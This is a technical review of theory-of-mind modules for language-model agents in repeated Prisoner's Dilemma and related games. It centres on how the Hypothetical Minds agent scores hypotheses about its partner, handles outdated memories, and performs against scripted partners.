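# Theory-of-mind modules for language-model agents in mixed-motive games: when to update beliefs about others, and what outdated memories do to them

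## Mixed-motive games, models of other players and memories that age

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 article about chimpanzees. Language models show this ability unevenly. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) found that they matched adults on some standard tests but did poorly on simple alterations of such tests. Some designers of AI agents add a theory-of-mind module instead of relying on the model alone. The module is a separate step in the agent's program that infers something about another player, such as its strategy or next move, and passes the result to the step that chooses the action.

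The conclusions such a module draws about other players can become outdated. A partner who cooperated for twenty rounds may stop, and an agent that still relies on its old judgment will do worse as a result. An agent can just as easily keep punishing a partner who stopped defecting long ago.

### Games in which interests partly conflict

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who described the relation between the players as "the mixture of mutual dependence and conflict, of partnership and competition".

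The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard mixed-motive game. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. These are the payoffs used in *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), the leading example of a language-model agent with a theory-of-mind module. Each cell lists the agent's payoff first, then the partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
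|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent earns more by defecting whatever the partner does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. The same is true for the partner, so if both follow this reasoning, they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) sets out the inequalities that make a game a social dilemma, and the four Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs satisfy all of them. Mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection (3 > 1) and cooperating alone (3 > 0). Two cooperators together earn more than a defector and its victim (6 > 5). A player must also have a motive to defect, either greed (5 > 3) or fear (1 > 0), and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both. The condition 6 > 5 matters once the game repeats, because two players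 who take turns exploiting each other average only 2.5 a round, compared with 3 if they both keep cooperating.

In a fully cooperative game, by contrast, all players share one reward. A common test is Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks earn joint credit for every dish. In a zero-sum game, such as Go or rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is the other's loss. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, expected much of the research on machine cooperation to keep to settings of pure common interest. They argued that researchers should also study mixed-motive settings, because trust, deception and commitment become problems in them.

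Several of the most careful experiments on theory-of-mind modules use kitchens and household chores. Their results on how to detect a change in the partner should carry over reasonably well to mixed-motive games, since the evidence in both is the partner's visible behaviour, though a partner with something to gain may disguise the change. Their results about cooperation carry over badly, because no player in a game like Overcooked gains by letting the shared task fail.

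### Why repetition makes the partner's strategy worth knowing

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model of the partner doesn't help the agent choose a move, because defecting scores higher whatever the partner does. In repeated play, the agent's move can change the partner's later moves in ways that depend on the partner's strategy. Two simple policies give the agent the following totals over ten rounds.

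| Partner's strategy | Agent always cooperates | Agent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 50 |
| Always defects | 0 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat: cooperates first, then copies the agent's last move | 30 | 14 |
| Grim: cooperates until the agent's first defection, then always defects | 30 | 14 |

Constant defection is the best reply to the first two partners and throws away more than half the available points against the other two.

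The calculation also depends on how long the game is likely to last. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ. Steady cooperation with a grim partner then has an expected value of 3/(1 − δ), while defecting from the start earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is the better choice when δ exceeds one half. Below that, the expected gains from later cooperation are smaller than the immediate gain from defecting.

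Finding out which kind of partner it has is risky for an agent. As long as the agent cooperates, the unconditional cooperator, the tit-for-tat player and the grim player make identical moves. A single test defection would distinguish the unconditional cooperator from the other two. The agent gains 2 points if the partner is an unconditional cooperator. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, the agent loses 1 point overall (5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3), provided it goes straight back to cooperating. If the partner is a grim player, the test ends cooperation for good.

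An agent needs a record of past play to model other players. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied the history length, the number of past rounds an agent can see when it chooses its move. Language-model agents largely failed to reciprocate when they saw no past rounds. With two rounds, they could treat recent moves as evidence of intent, and cooperation rose sharply in most models.

### Where the module sits in the agent

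A language model takes in text and returns text, and by itself it retains nothing from one call to the next. To make a player out of it, a programmer wraps it in code that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the harness. For a game, the harness typically runs a loop:

1. Observation: the harness describes in words what the agent can currently see.
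2. Memory: it adds the description to a store of earlier observations, moves and rewards.
3. Planning: it sends the model the relevant part of that store and asks for a plan.
4. Action: ordinary code turns the plan into moves, whose results become the next observation.

The theory-of-mind module belongs between memory and planning. It reads the record of the partner's actions and returns a statement such as "this partner copies my last move", which the planner receives with its other inputs. Some designs combine inference about the partner and planning in a single model call. In the household tasks of *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026), the model writes the partner's likely next action and then its own in the same answer.

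Memory matters a lot in this loop because most of these games are partially observable. The agent sees only part of the current state and has to fill in the rest from old observations. Plans can also become outdated, because one plan usually covers many moves and the harness may carry them all out before it calls the model again. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, studied agents that correctly judged what their partner was doing but kept following a plan made before the partner changed course.

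### Revising an estimate of the partner

The textbook method for revising an opinion about a partner is Bayes' rule. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses, each a stated guess about the partner's strategy that yields predictions, and gives each a probability. After every move it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance that this hypothesis had assigned to the move, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

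P(h | move) = P(move | h) · P(h) / Σ P(move | h′) · P(h′)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses h′.

Suppose an agent has been cooperating and considers two hypotheses about its partner. A "reciprocator" would answer cooperation with cooperation 90% of the time, an "exploiter" only 20% of the time. The agent starts out 80% confident that its partner is a reciprocator, and the partner defects. Multiplying each prior by the probability of defection gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the reciprocator and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the exploiter, so the probability of a reciprocator falls to 0.08/0.24, or one third. A second defection lowers it to about 6%.

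If the same partner cooperates ten times before it turns exploiter, the ten old observations weigh so much that the agent needs eight defections in a row before it considers "exploiter" the more likely hypothesis. This calculation is correct only if a partner's strategy never changes. If the agent instead allows a 5% chance of a switch before each round, two defections are enough. However, the agent also reacts more strongly to mistakes, and one accidental defection by a genuine reciprocator now cuts its confidence that the partner is a reciprocator from about 98% to 65%. Any rule for discounting old evidence has to balance noticing real changes quickly against overreacting to accidents.

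A language model can supply the predictions used in the rule. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that helps a person build something the two see from different viewpoints. For every goal the person might have, one model call generates the actions that would make sense. A second call rates how well those actions fit what the person did, and this rating replaces P(move | h). The designer then doesn't have to write a probability table for every strategy, but the ratings aren't guaranteed to behave like probabilities.

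### When to consult the module

Model calls cost money and take time, so the harness needs a trigger, a rule for when to query the module or revise the plan. These are separate decisions, so an agent can update its estimate after every move but keep the same plan for a hundred moves.

A clock trigger fires at fixed intervals, say every ten steps. It is trivial to build and requires no knowledge of the game. However, it makes calls even when nothing is happening, and if the partner changes strategy just after one check, the agent may not respond until the next. A shorter interval reduces this delay but requires more calls.

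Event triggers fire when something specific happens, such as an encounter ending or a dish being delivered. Hypothetical Minds uses one, and at its default settings each query takes eight model calls until the agent has settled on a hypothesis. The total number of calls depends on how often the triggering events occur. Goel and colleagues tried a rule that triggered a new plan whenever the partner completed a task or was holding a relevant item. This happened between 6 and 169 times an episode, depending on the kitchen and the partner. If the partner changes its mind between two such events, the agent finds out only at the next one.

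The remaining family of methods updates beliefs after a failed prediction. The agent predicts what the partner will do if its current estimate is right, and reconsiders when the partner does something the estimate made improbable. With a steady partner, this requires almost no planning calls. The comparison has to run continuously, however, so Goel and colleagues limit the computation by using a small statistical procedure instead of a language model. This approach can miss a change that doesn't affect the partner's moves. If a tit-for-tat partner becomes an unconditional cooperator while the agent is cooperating, every move still matches the prediction and the agent doesn't reconsider. The threshold is also hard to set, because the agent will make a new plan after every slip if it is too sensitive and mistake a real change for a slip if it is too lax.

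### Three things that go out of date

A stale memory is a stored observation or conclusion that was true when the agent recorded it but no longer is. In games with other players, the agent's record of the world, its estimate of the partner's strategy, or the partner's beliefs can be stale.

An agent's simplest memory is its record of the world. In their basic condition, the household agents of Szlatincsán and colleagues update their map only from what they see themselves. If the partner carries a cup from the dining table to the kitchen while the agent is in another room, the cup stays on the table in the agent's map until the agent looks again. A common precaution is to store a timestamp (the step or date) with each observation, so that the agent can work out how old the observation is. Cross and colleagues attach one to every sighting and warn the model in its prompt that its memory may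 be outdated. Age is at best a rough guide to whether an observation still holds, because a wall seen 500 steps ago is still there, while a resource lying next to the partner may be gone in five.

An agent's estimate of its partner's strategy can become outdated even while its map is accurate. Looking at the board again won't correct the estimate, because the agent inferred the strategy and never saw it. Other memories and plans can also depend on that estimate. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models notice that stored facts about a user have expired, found that models struggled to recognise when one change should invalidate related memories. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the corresponding failure would be an agent that stops describing its partner as an unconditional cooperator but still plans to exploit that partner.

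A partner's beliefs may also be out of date, even when the agent's are current. Developmental psychologists use the Sally–Anne story to test whether children understand this. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Children are asked where Sally will look for the marble when she returns, and the right answer is the basket, where she left it. Van Duijn and colleagues report that in an earlier version, about a boy called Maxi and some chocolate, none of the three- to four-year-olds answered correctly, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. They add that a language model's correct answer proves little, since these stories and their solutions are widely available online. Small changes to the story, such as giving the cupboards transparent doors, sharply lowered the scores of earlier models.

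To predict Sally, an agent has to store both the marble's present position and the position where she last saw it. Overwriting the old position with the new one would correct the agent's map but delete the information it needs to predict Sally, who will act on the old position. The same holds for reputations. An agent that has stopped defecting may face a partner who still expects defection and so defects too. The agent may then have to cooperate for several rounds at a payoff of 0 before the partner updates its estimate.

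An accurate, up-to-date model of the partner does not guarantee kinder play. Against the unconditional cooperator in the ten-round table, an agent with such a model scores more by defecting, earning 50 points instead of 30. Nguyen counts exploitation among the risks of better theory of mind in language models, and Dafoe and colleagues warned that skill at cooperating is hard to separate from skill at coercion. Whether a module helps therefore has to be established case by case, by asking when the agent updates its model of the partner, how old evidence affects that model and the moves that follow from it, and whether cooperation rises or falls as a result.

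## Hypothetical Minds: a model of the partner updated after each encounter

Hypothetical Minds is a language-model agent that writes guesses about another player's strategy in plain English, uses each guess to predict that player's next move, and favours the guesses whose predictions come true. Cross and colleagues at Stanford University presented it at ICLR in 2025. They tested it with GPT-4 in 30 scenarios across four games, without telling it the other players' strategies. Only one of the games is mixed-motive, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with ten of the scenarios. Two are zero-sum versions of rock-paper-scissors, one for two players and one for eight, and the fourth is a fully cooperative cooking game.

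### The rules of the games

All four games come from Melting Pot, a collection of more than 50 multi-player games for testing how an agent copes with players it has never met. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of these games called "in the Matrix", which includes the Prisoner's Dilemma and both versions of rock-paper-scissors. Players in these games put a move together by walking around a map and collecting coloured resources, instead of picking one from a list.

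In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the map is a grid of 23 by 15 cells with green boxes for cooperation and red boxes for defection. Each player starts with one box of each colour in its inventory and can collect more. A player can fire a beam at the other, and a hit starts an encounter, in which both players receive rewards based on a comparison of their inventories. Neither player can see the other's inventory. Each sees only a five-by-five window of cells, which reaches three cells ahead, one behind and two to either side.

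The payment depends on the proportions in the inventories. If g and r are the green and red shares of the agent's inventory, and G and R those of the partner's, the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs give

agent's reward = 3gG + 0gR + 5rG + 1rR

If the agent collects four green boxes and its partner collects four red ones, the agent holds five green and one red, and the partner holds the reverse. The agent then earns 0.69 and the partner 4.03, whereas the plain game would give them 0 and 5. Two players with five green and one red each earn 2.81, and two with one green and five red each earn 1.47. A player can also gain by cooperating only partially, which means holding a smaller share of green. If one player holds five green and one red and the other holds two green and one red, the first earns 2.28 and the second 3.11.

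After an encounter, both inventories go back to one of each colour, both players leave the map for five steps, and play continues. An episode lasts at least 1,000 steps, then has a 10% chance of ending after every further 100, so the average is about 2,000 steps. Trained agents usually have more than 50 encounters per episode. At one encounter every 40 steps, the chance that another will follow averages about 96% even late in the episode, far above the 50% at which steady cooperation with a grim partner becomes worthwhile.

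According to *The Matrix*, the documentation of a version of these games for another software library, a collected box stays away for ten steps and then has a 2% chance of returning at each step. It is therefore gone for about 60 steps on average. An old sighting of a box can become false when somebody takes the box and true again when it returns.

### From the map to a plan

GPT-4 plays from text rather than images. The harness cuts each picture of the map into small patches, matches them against patches the researchers had labelled by hand, and lists the objects of each kind with their coordinates. It stores these lists in memory with the results of past encounters.

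Two components then call the language model. The theory-of-mind module chooses a general aim, such as collecting mostly green before the next encounter. The Subgoal module breaks this aim into commands, usually three to six, for walking to a given cell or firing at the partner. Ordinary code finds the shortest path and carries out the steps.

The model also gets considerable help from its instructions. They explain the payoffs, recommend collecting at least six boxes of one colour to play a strategy strongly, and specify that the partner will only ever collect one colour before an encounter. Cross and colleagues list this reliance on hand-written rules and prompts among the limitations of their design.

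### Five steps after every encounter

The harness queries the theory-of-mind module after each encounter. The module then goes through five steps:

1. Estimate what the partner played. The model works back from the agent's own inventory and reward to the inventory that the partner must have had. The harness records the play as cooperation or defection, whichever colour was in the majority.
2. Score the old hypotheses. Before the encounter, each hypothesis under test produced a prediction. A correct one raises the hypothesis's score and a wrong one lowers it.
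3. Generate or refine a hypothesis. The model receives the whole record of encounters, together with up to five of the best earlier hypotheses, provided their scores are above zero. It can write a new hypothesis, improve an old one or repeat one that already fits. The harness skips this step as long as one hypothesis has a score above a set threshold, which makes it "validated".
4. Predict the next play. The model predicts what the partner will collect next if a given hypothesis is true.
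5. Choose a response. The model decides what the agent should collect.

The estimate in the opening step is less uncertain in the Prisoner's Dilemma because there are only two colours, so the equation above has a single unknown and gives G = (reward − r)/(3g + 4r). An agent with five green, one red and a reward of 0.69 can calculate that one sixth of its partner's inventory was green. Rock-paper-scissors has three colours, so one reward can fit several inventories. If the agent carries three rock, one paper and one scissors, a reward of zero could mean that the opponent collected only rock or that it collected paper and scissors equally. Cross and colleagues leave the estimate to the language model in both games and give it worked examples. If the model makes an arithmetic mistake here, the result enters the record as if it were an observation. The estimate may be unnecessary, because *The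 Matrix* lists an observation called "interaction inventories" with two numbers for each of the two players.

Reducing the estimate to a single word also loses information. A partner that used to collect six green boxes and now collects two still counts as a cooperator, although the drop may be a sign that it is about to defect.

Choosing a response is much harder in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that expects rock should play paper, and Cross and colleagues considered this reasoning so straightforward that they combined the prediction and the response in one model call. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response to expected cooperation is not obvious because it depends on how the partner will react later. The module has no separate step for comparing the partner's reactions to different moves. The model only has instructions to consider how its plays affect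 the partner's strategy and to keep the long-term consequences in mind.

In the cooking game, the agent updates its model of the partner when a dish is delivered. Ordinary code labels what the partner did, for example "Teammate picked up a tomato", and the language model predicts the partner's next action in words. A prediction can be right without matching the label exactly, so another call to the language model judges whether it came true. One of the test partners never moves, so with that partner the agent has to cook and deliver a whole dish by itself before the first update.

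The module updates its model of the partner only after an encounter. If the partner switches from green to red, the agent doesn't respond until after the next encounter, even if it sees the partner picking up red boxes before then.

### How a hypothesis gains and loses its standing

Every hypothesis has a value V, which starts at zero. After each encounter the harness changes it by the rule

V ← V + α(r − V)

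where r is +1 if the prediction was correct and −1 if it was wrong. The learning rate α, which Cross and colleagues set at 0.3, determines how far one result moves the value. The rule comes from Rescorla and Wagner's model of animal conditioning, in which learning depends on the difference between what happened and what the animal expected. A hypothesis counts as validated once V reaches 0.7.

The table follows a hypothesis that makes four correct predictions, one wrong one and then three more correct ones.

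| Prediction | V before | V after | Validated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0.30 | No |
| Correct | 0.30 | 0.51 | No |
| Correct | 0.51 | 0.66 | No |
| Correct | 0.66 | 0.76 | Yes |
| Wrong | 0.76 | 0.23 | No |
| Correct | 0.23 | 0.46 | No |
| Correct | 0.46 | 0.62 | No |
| Correct | 0.62 | 0.74 | Yes |

After n correct predictions in a row, V equals 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which first exceeds 0.7 when n is four. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same rule and settings, gives three as the typical number, but a new hypothesis whose V starts at zero needs four. The agent needs one encounter before it can form a hypothesis, so the earliest possible validation comes after the fifth encounter.

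A wrong prediction changes V to 0.7V − 0.3. Even a hypothesis at the maximum value of 1 drops to 0.4, so a validated hypothesis always loses that status after one wrong prediction. It then usually needs three correct predictions to be validated again.

This severity makes the agent quick to abandon an outdated conclusion. In the earlier example of a partner that starts exploiting after cooperating ten times, an agent using ordinary Bayesian updating needed eight defections to change its conclusion. Under the Hypothetical Minds rule, the value of "reciprocator" falls from 0.97 to 0.38 at the first defection. If the harness had been scoring both hypotheses all along, "exploiter" would have the higher value after the second. The latest result makes up 30% of the value and the last ten make up 97%, so older results barely affect it.

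This speed is a drawback with a noisy partner, one that sometimes departs from its own strategy by accident. Suppose a hypothesis is correct with probability p at each encounter. The average of r is then p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, and V fluctuates around the same number. For V to average 0.7, p has to be 0.85. A hypothesis that is right less often spends much of its time below the threshold, even if no better one exists. For example, if a partner cooperates at random 70% of the time, the best prediction is always "cooperate", but its value averages only 0.4, so the agent keeps looking for a pattern that doesn't exist.

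A hypothesis with 85% accuracy still loses its validated status for a few encounters after every miss. If the misses are independent, it is above the threshold in about 60% of encounters. The figure rises to about 74% at 90% accuracy, which is the best any hypothesis can do against a tit-for-tat partner that makes a mistake one time in ten.

In the remaining quarter of encounters, no hypothesis is above the threshold, and by default the agent acts on the one it generated most recently. After one accidental defection, it can therefore replace an explanation that was right ten times out of eleven with an untested guess. Cross and colleagues reduce this risk by showing the model its best earlier hypotheses in the prompt and telling it to repeat any that already explains the data very well. Their code also has an option to use the hypothesis with the highest value instead, which seems safer with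 noisy partners.

The value has another weakness, which matters more in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in rock-paper-scissors. A hypothesis gains value by predicting the partner's next play given what the agent has been doing, even if it is wrong about what the partner would do if the agent behaved differently. Unconditional cooperators, tit-for-tat players and grim players all cooperate with an agent that keeps cooperating, so a hypothesis describing any of them will reach 0.76 after four encounters. The one the model wrote first reaches that value first, and the agent then stops generating alternatives. The module can thus validate the hypothesis "always cooperates" for a grim partner and lead the agent to defect.

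Scoring forecasts this way can also be used to check agents outside games. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes that companies test groups of AI agents by having each agent write a one-sentence forecast of what the others will do. In its example, an agent that manages stock wrongly expects the agent that sets prices to lower them. Repeated errors of this kind would suggest that the agents hold wrong assumptions about one another, even if each does its own job well.

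### Two memories, and what can go stale in them

Hypothetical Minds stores what it saw on the map separately from what happened in encounters. The map memory records where and when the agent saw each kind of object, such as a yellow box at (7, 3) at step 1091. The Subgoal module receives these sightings when it plans a route. The prompt gives a general warning about outdated memories, but the model has to judge how far to trust a sighting of a given age.

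The theory-of-mind module gets its evidence from a list of the agent's inventories and rewards in past encounters, which is stored separately from the map. An outdated map therefore can't directly distort the agent's model of its partner. If the agent walks to a green box that is no longer there, it loses time and the next encounter comes later, but the module still receives a correct account of what the agent carried and earned in it.

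This separation also deprives the module of useful evidence. Agapiou and colleagues point out that a player can identify a defector by watching which resources it collects, without waiting for the results of encounters. Missing boxes can also be evidence. In a two-player game, if the agent saw four green boxes in a corner and finds the corner empty 30 steps later, its partner has probably been collecting green. Hypothetical Minds uses the empty corner only as a reason to walk elsewhere. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the module works at a more abstract level than movements on the map, and they leave combining the two to future research.

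The model of the partner is vulnerable to one kind of staleness, old evidence about the partner's strategy. The record of an encounter stays accurate, but a partner's cooperation in the twelfth encounter may be a poor guide to its behavior in the fortieth. The scoring rule discounts old results, but the step that generates hypotheses gives the language model the entire history with no such discount. If a partner defects after 30 rounds of cooperation, the language model could reasonably attribute the defection to chance. It can also notice a break in the pattern, because the list is in order. However, the published prompt for generating hypotheses has no warning about old encounters comparable to the one about old sightings.

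Stored conclusions can also become outdated. Once a hypothesis is validated, the agent uses only that one to make predictions, and the values of the others stop changing. For example, another hypothesis valued at 0.6 after the sixth encounter still has that value after the fortieth, although it hasn't been tested since. If the validated hypothesis then fails, this old value helps decide which alternatives the model is given.

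The problem is larger in the eight-player version of rock-paper-scissors. The agent keeps a separate set of hypotheses for each of its seven opponents and updates a set only when it meets that opponent. When the agent decides whom to seek out next, its prompt lists the hypothesis about each opponent with its value but not its age, even though some opponents change strategy after two encounters. Goel and colleagues rebuilt Hypothetical Minds as a comparison for their own agent in cooperative kitchen tasks. Their version stores the step at which the agent created each hypothesis next to its reliability score. This gives the hypothesis's age but not the time since it was last tested, which would be more useful for deciding whether to trust it.

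### Model calls and costs

Until the agent has a validated hypothesis, each query of the module takes 3 + k model calls, where k is the number of old hypotheses being tested. One call estimates the partner's inventory, one writes a new hypothesis, and k + 1 calls make predictions, one for each old hypothesis and one for the new one. With the default k of five, the total is eight calls. After validation, each query takes two calls, one for the estimate and one for the prediction and response together.

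Over 50 encounters at these rates, an agent that never settles on a hypothesis makes 400 calls, while one that settles after the tenth encounter and never has to reconsider makes 160. Noise in the partner's behavior adds calls as well as misleading the agent. If the partner slips one time in ten, even an agent with a correct hypothesis averages between three and four calls per query, because each slip makes it test alternatives again.

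Cross and colleagues report the cost of a 1,000-step episode of two-player rock-paper-scissors, at the prices of the time:

| Agent | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical Minds with GPT-4 | $10 | 45 minutes |
| Reflexion: reviews the results of its own plans | $8 | 42 minutes |
| ReAct: reasons before it acts | $6 | 14 minutes |
| PlanReAct: makes a general plan, then acts | $4 | 21 minutes |
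| Hypothetical Minds with GPT-3.5 | $1 | 24 minutes |

PlanReAct is the most informative comparison because it differs from Hypothetical Minds only in making its general plan without the module's steps. By this comparison, the module raised the cost of an episode two and a half times. Episodes that cost more than $10 tended to bring lower rewards, mainly because an agent that fails to find a good hypothesis keeps searching, which adds to the cost.

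### Which parts of the module matter

Cross and colleagues removed parts of the module to find out what each one contributes. They ran these ablations in two-player rock-paper-scissors, a zero-sum game, against nine kinds of opponent.

In the simplest variant, the model did all the reasoning in a single call, without scoring or refining its hypotheses. Splitting the reasoning into separate calls consistently improved the results. Adding scores for the hypotheses raised the average reward above 10 against every kind of opponent. Letting the model refine its best hypotheses helped most against an opponent that always plays the best reply to the agent's previous move, a strategy that is hard to guess from scratch.

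Another variant still scored and refined strategies but dropped the questions about the opponent's mind. The model wrote strategies for itself, and the harness scored them by the rewards they earned or, by the model's estimate, would have earned. This worked very well against opponents that adapt but poorly against those that always play the same thing. The result suggests that asking explicitly what the opponent is doing helps an agent recognise simple behaviour. But this variant also changed the scoring method, so dropping the questions may not explain the whole result.

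Agents did better when they tested a few old hypotheses than when they tested none, because they could keep a good explanation instead of having to find it again after every encounter. Testing more than three brought little further gain, and testing more than five may have done harm.

Cross and colleagues also varied the learning rate and the threshold, using the cheaper model Llama 3 and two of the nine kinds of opponent. The agent did better than chance at every setting, and better with smaller learning rates. A smaller rate makes the agent slower both to validate a hypothesis and to drop one. At α = 0.1, a hypothesis needs 12 correct predictions in a row to be validated, but one with a value of 1 falls only to 0.8 after a miss and stays validated. That would help with a noisy partner but hurt with one that changes strategy often.

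In a separate analysis, the agent's rewards were close to zero or negative while it gathered information, rose shortly before validation and stayed high afterwards. Part of this rise is built into the definition of validation, because a hypothesis is validated after several correct predictions in a row, and a rock-paper-scissors player who predicts correctly normally wins. The high rewards after validation are better evidence, since they show that the opponent's behaviour continued to fit the hypothesis.

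These results carry over only partly to mixed-motive games. Scoring should still help an agent find an accurate description of another player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the module estimates and scores the partner's plays in the same way, but an accurate description is less closely tied to a high reward there. The nearest thing to an ablation in that game is the comparison with PlanReAct, which earned less than Hypothetical Minds with some partners and more with others. Cross and colleagues did compare language models in all but one case across the four games, and GPT-4 did best throughout. Llama 3 outperformed GPT-3.5 in two-player rock-paper-scissors and in the kitchen but fell behind it in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

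In a 2025 follow-up, Cross and colleagues dropped the map and had the agent, now running on GPT-4o, play 300 rounds of ordinary rock-paper-scissors against each of seven bots, which followed their rules only 90% of the time. The agent still won 74–77% of rounds against most of the bots with simple rules, such as always playing the move that beats their own last one. People who had played the same bots won 58–67% against the simple ones. The method therefore still works with 10% noise, even though its hypotheses often lose their validated status.

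Against bots whose rule depended on whether they had just won, lost or tied, the agent did only modestly better than chance. When the researchers gave it a correct description of the bot's strategy, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven bots. It did nearly as well when it got a list of all seven strategies and had to find the right one by scoring them. This suggests that the agent had trouble generating the correct hypothesis, since scoring usually identified it once it was on the list. Testing up to nine hypotheses at once was no better than testing one, and making the model's guesses more random worsened performance. A hint to watch how the bot's moves varied with the previous result raised the win rates against two of the difficult bots to 67% and 72%.

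In this experiment, a bot that repeated the agent's last move, as a tit-for-tat player does in the Prisoner's Dilemma, beat the GPT-4o version of Hypothetical Minds more often than expected by chance. GPT-4o tended to mistake the copying for an attempt to counter its last move. The same agent running on Llama 3 handled this bot well, so the problem was the guesses GPT-4o tended to make, not the scoring.

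Keeping several hypotheses does seem to help in other settings. *MindZero* (2026) describes a model that infers what people want from what they do, and measures how much its inferences speed up a task. The speedup was about 19% when the model kept a set of hypotheses and 10% when it kept only the most likely one. Removing a training bonus that discouraged early overconfidence cut the speedup to 5%. The results may differ because the amount of evidence differs. Over 300 rounds, an agent can discard a wrong hypothesis and try another, whereas a helper that has seen only a few actions benefits from keeping several possibilities in mind.

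None of the ablations varied the trigger or removed the timestamps. Cross and colleagues did not compare querying after every encounter with querying after every fifth, or when the partner visibly starts to collect a different colour. They also did not test whether the warning about outdated sightings changes how the agent moves, or whether the module would do better with only the most recent encounters in its prompt. The good results of Hypothetical Minds therefore support scoring hypotheses by their predictions, but they give no reason to prefer when it updates or how it stores memories to the alternatives.

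## Hypothetical Minds in the Prisoner's Dilemma, partner by partner

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Hypothetical Minds earned more than other language-model agents with most partners who return cooperation. With a partner who cooperates at first and later starts defecting, it earned less than any of them. Cross and colleagues paired it with ten scripted partners for five episodes each. They report the agent's reward, but not what its partners earned or how often both sides cooperated.

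### The partners and the competing agents

The partners come with Melting Pot. One always cooperates, one always defects, and in a third scenario the partner is one of these two, picked at random for each episode. A grim partner starts punishing after the agent's first defection, and a more lenient version starts after the second. Another partner plays tit-for-tat, and a noisy version of it sometimes defects when it should cooperate. Another cooperates for a while and then defects. The last two defect from the start but switch to tit-for-tat or noisy tit-for-tat once the agent defects in return.

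Three of the five competing agents, ReAct, Reflexion and PlanReAct, also appeared in the cost comparison. Like Hypothetical Minds, they run on GPT-4 and use the Subgoal module, but they have no theory-of-mind module. The other two use no language model and learned the game by trial and error, whereas Hypothetical Minds had no training in it. One uses PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard learning method, and Cross and colleagues trained it for 100 million steps. The other uses OPRE (options as responses), which learns a set of general responses to other players' behaviour, and Agapiou and colleagues trained it for a billion steps.

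These are the average rewards per episode. PPO came last with every partner, averaging 16.4, and is not in the table.

| Partner | Hypothetical Minds | PlanReAct | ReAct | Reflexion | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates or always defects, at random | 40.6 | 37.0 | 57.9 | 44.5 | 67.2 |
| Always cooperates | 78.7 | 78.8 | 77.3 | 87.2 | 102.5 |
| Always defects | 21.9 | 22.5 | 24.0 | 22.1 | 34.5 |
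| Grim | 31.6 | 25.2 | 29.2 | 28.8 | 36.3 |
| Grim after two defections | 27.8 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 29.3 | 38.1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 52.5 | 42.2 | 35.8 | 33.9 | 37.4 |
| Noisy tit-for-tat | 46.7 | 42.0 | 41.9 | 40.3 | 47.8 |
| Cooperates, later defects | 20.9 | 24.9 | 28.4 | 25.1 | 38.3 |
| Defects until punished, then tit-for-tat | 42.1 | 36.8 | 30.1 | 31.0 | 38.7 |
| Defects until punished, then noisy tit-for-tat | 45.3 | 40.6 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 46.7 |
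| Average | 40.8 | 37.8 | 39.2 | 37.7 | 48.8 |

The first row is weak evidence of skill. ReAct's 57.9 is about what it would average with three cooperators and two defectors, and Hypothetical Minds' 40.6 is about what it would average with two cooperators and three defectors. Without that row, Hypothetical Minds still averages 40.8, while the other three language agents average 37 to 38.

OPRE's scores in the table may not be comparable with the other agents' scores. Cross and colleagues adjusted rewards for episode length, using 1,200 steps as the standard in their ablations. They took OPRE's scores from Agapiou and colleagues and do not state whether they adjusted those too. Episodes average about 2,000 steps, so if OPRE's scores were not adjusted, converting them to 1,200 steps would lower its average to about 29 and eliminate its lead. OPRE's scores with different partners can still be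 compared with each other.

### Forgiveness and punishment

Hypothetical Minds made its largest gain with the tit-for-tat partner, earning 52.5 compared with 42.2 for PlanReAct, the next-best language agent. One defection can start a long cycle with this partner. The partner copies the defection at the next encounter, when the agent may already be cooperating again. If the agent then retaliates, the two take turns exploiting each other. With inventories of five boxes to one, each player averages 2.36 per encounter in this cycle, compared with 2.81 under mutual cooperation. The agent can end the cycle immediately by cooperating after the partner defects.

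Cross and colleagues found that the other language agents repeatedly fell into this cycle, while Hypothetical Minds cooperated more consistently and forgave some defections. OPRE seems to have cooperated little. It earned almost as little with tit-for-tat (37.4) as with the steady defector (34.5), while Hypothetical Minds earned 2.4 times as much with tit-for-tat as with the defector.

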